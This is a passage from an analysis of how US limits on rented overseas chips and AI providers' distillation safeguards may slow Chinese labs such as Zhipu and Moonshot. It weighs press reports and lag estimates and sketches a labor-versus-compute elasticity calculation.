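The main source for the delays is a Reuters report of November 26, 2026, which relies on anonymous sources and was published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and said the remote access rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

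The rule took effect only a week before the report, so it can hardly explain why Zhipu was already late, though suppliers may have become more cautious before then. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If so, Zhipu partly made up for the missing flagship with better methods.

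Moonshot depends more on rented chips. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between releases could grow to 12 or more if the company lost all its computing abroad, and that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. The next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot was also looking to rent chips in Europe and, according to The Information, had dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

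A second person told Reuters that distillation safeguards had slowed Moonshot too, and that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because data from Anthropic and OpenAI was harder to get. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan expects the safeguards to hurt laboratories sooner than the limits on rented chips, because the safeguards affect the post-training done for intermediate releases. He expects the chip limits to hurt the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Existing operators have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, so much of the rule's effect was still to come when these reports appeared.

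The claim that Chinese models could fall nine months behind comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The article starts with Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. It argues that tighter chip controls and distillation safeguards could widen the gap to nine months, but gives no calculation or source for that number. It also cites Reuters in blaming Zhipu's delay on reduced access to chips, but Reuters' source linked the existing delay to the safeguards.

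Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, close to the average lag of seven months it found for earlier years. Lags in those years ranged from 4 to 14 months, so even a nine-month lag would not by itself show that the new restrictions had worked.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. But the company had recently changed its index and added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse, so some of the apparent widening of the gap comes from the new index. Measuring the rest would require scoring the older models on the new tests.

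### What separates labor from other causes

The record up to mid-2026 suggests that skilled developers can stay within a year of the leaders with perhaps an eighth of the compute. It does not show that hosted agents made this possible, because these developers had access to rented chips, distilled data and published research, and some of them shared methods with each other. A recipient elsewhere could read the same papers and download the same models without using hosted agents, so only progress beyond what those resources allow would count as a benefit of hosting.

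The events of autumn 2026 don't isolate the value of labor either. Chips and distilled data became harder to get at about the same time, and providers' defenses against distillation can also block accounts that engineers use for coding. If a laboratory slows down after losing access to Claude, outsiders can't easily tell whether the cause is the loss of training data or the loss of coding help.

The February deadline could be a better test of how much compute matters. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its chips. All four face the same restrictions on American models, so if Moonshot and Alibaba slow down much more than the other two after February, the loss of rented chips is the most likely reason. New rentals in Europe or trouble with Huawei's chips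 could make the comparison less reliable.

Moonshot's forecast could also help estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments. Suppose the time between releases is inversely proportional to research output, the company's labor stays the same, and labor has a weight of 0.41. For the time between releases to double, Moonshot would have to lose half its compute if σ is near 0, about 63 percent if σ is 0.5, and about 75 percent if σ is 2. To use this method, researchers would need to know how much of its compute Moonshot rents abroad. They would also have to exclude the extra time the final training run takes on fewer chips, which would lengthen the gap between releases even if research continued at the same pace.
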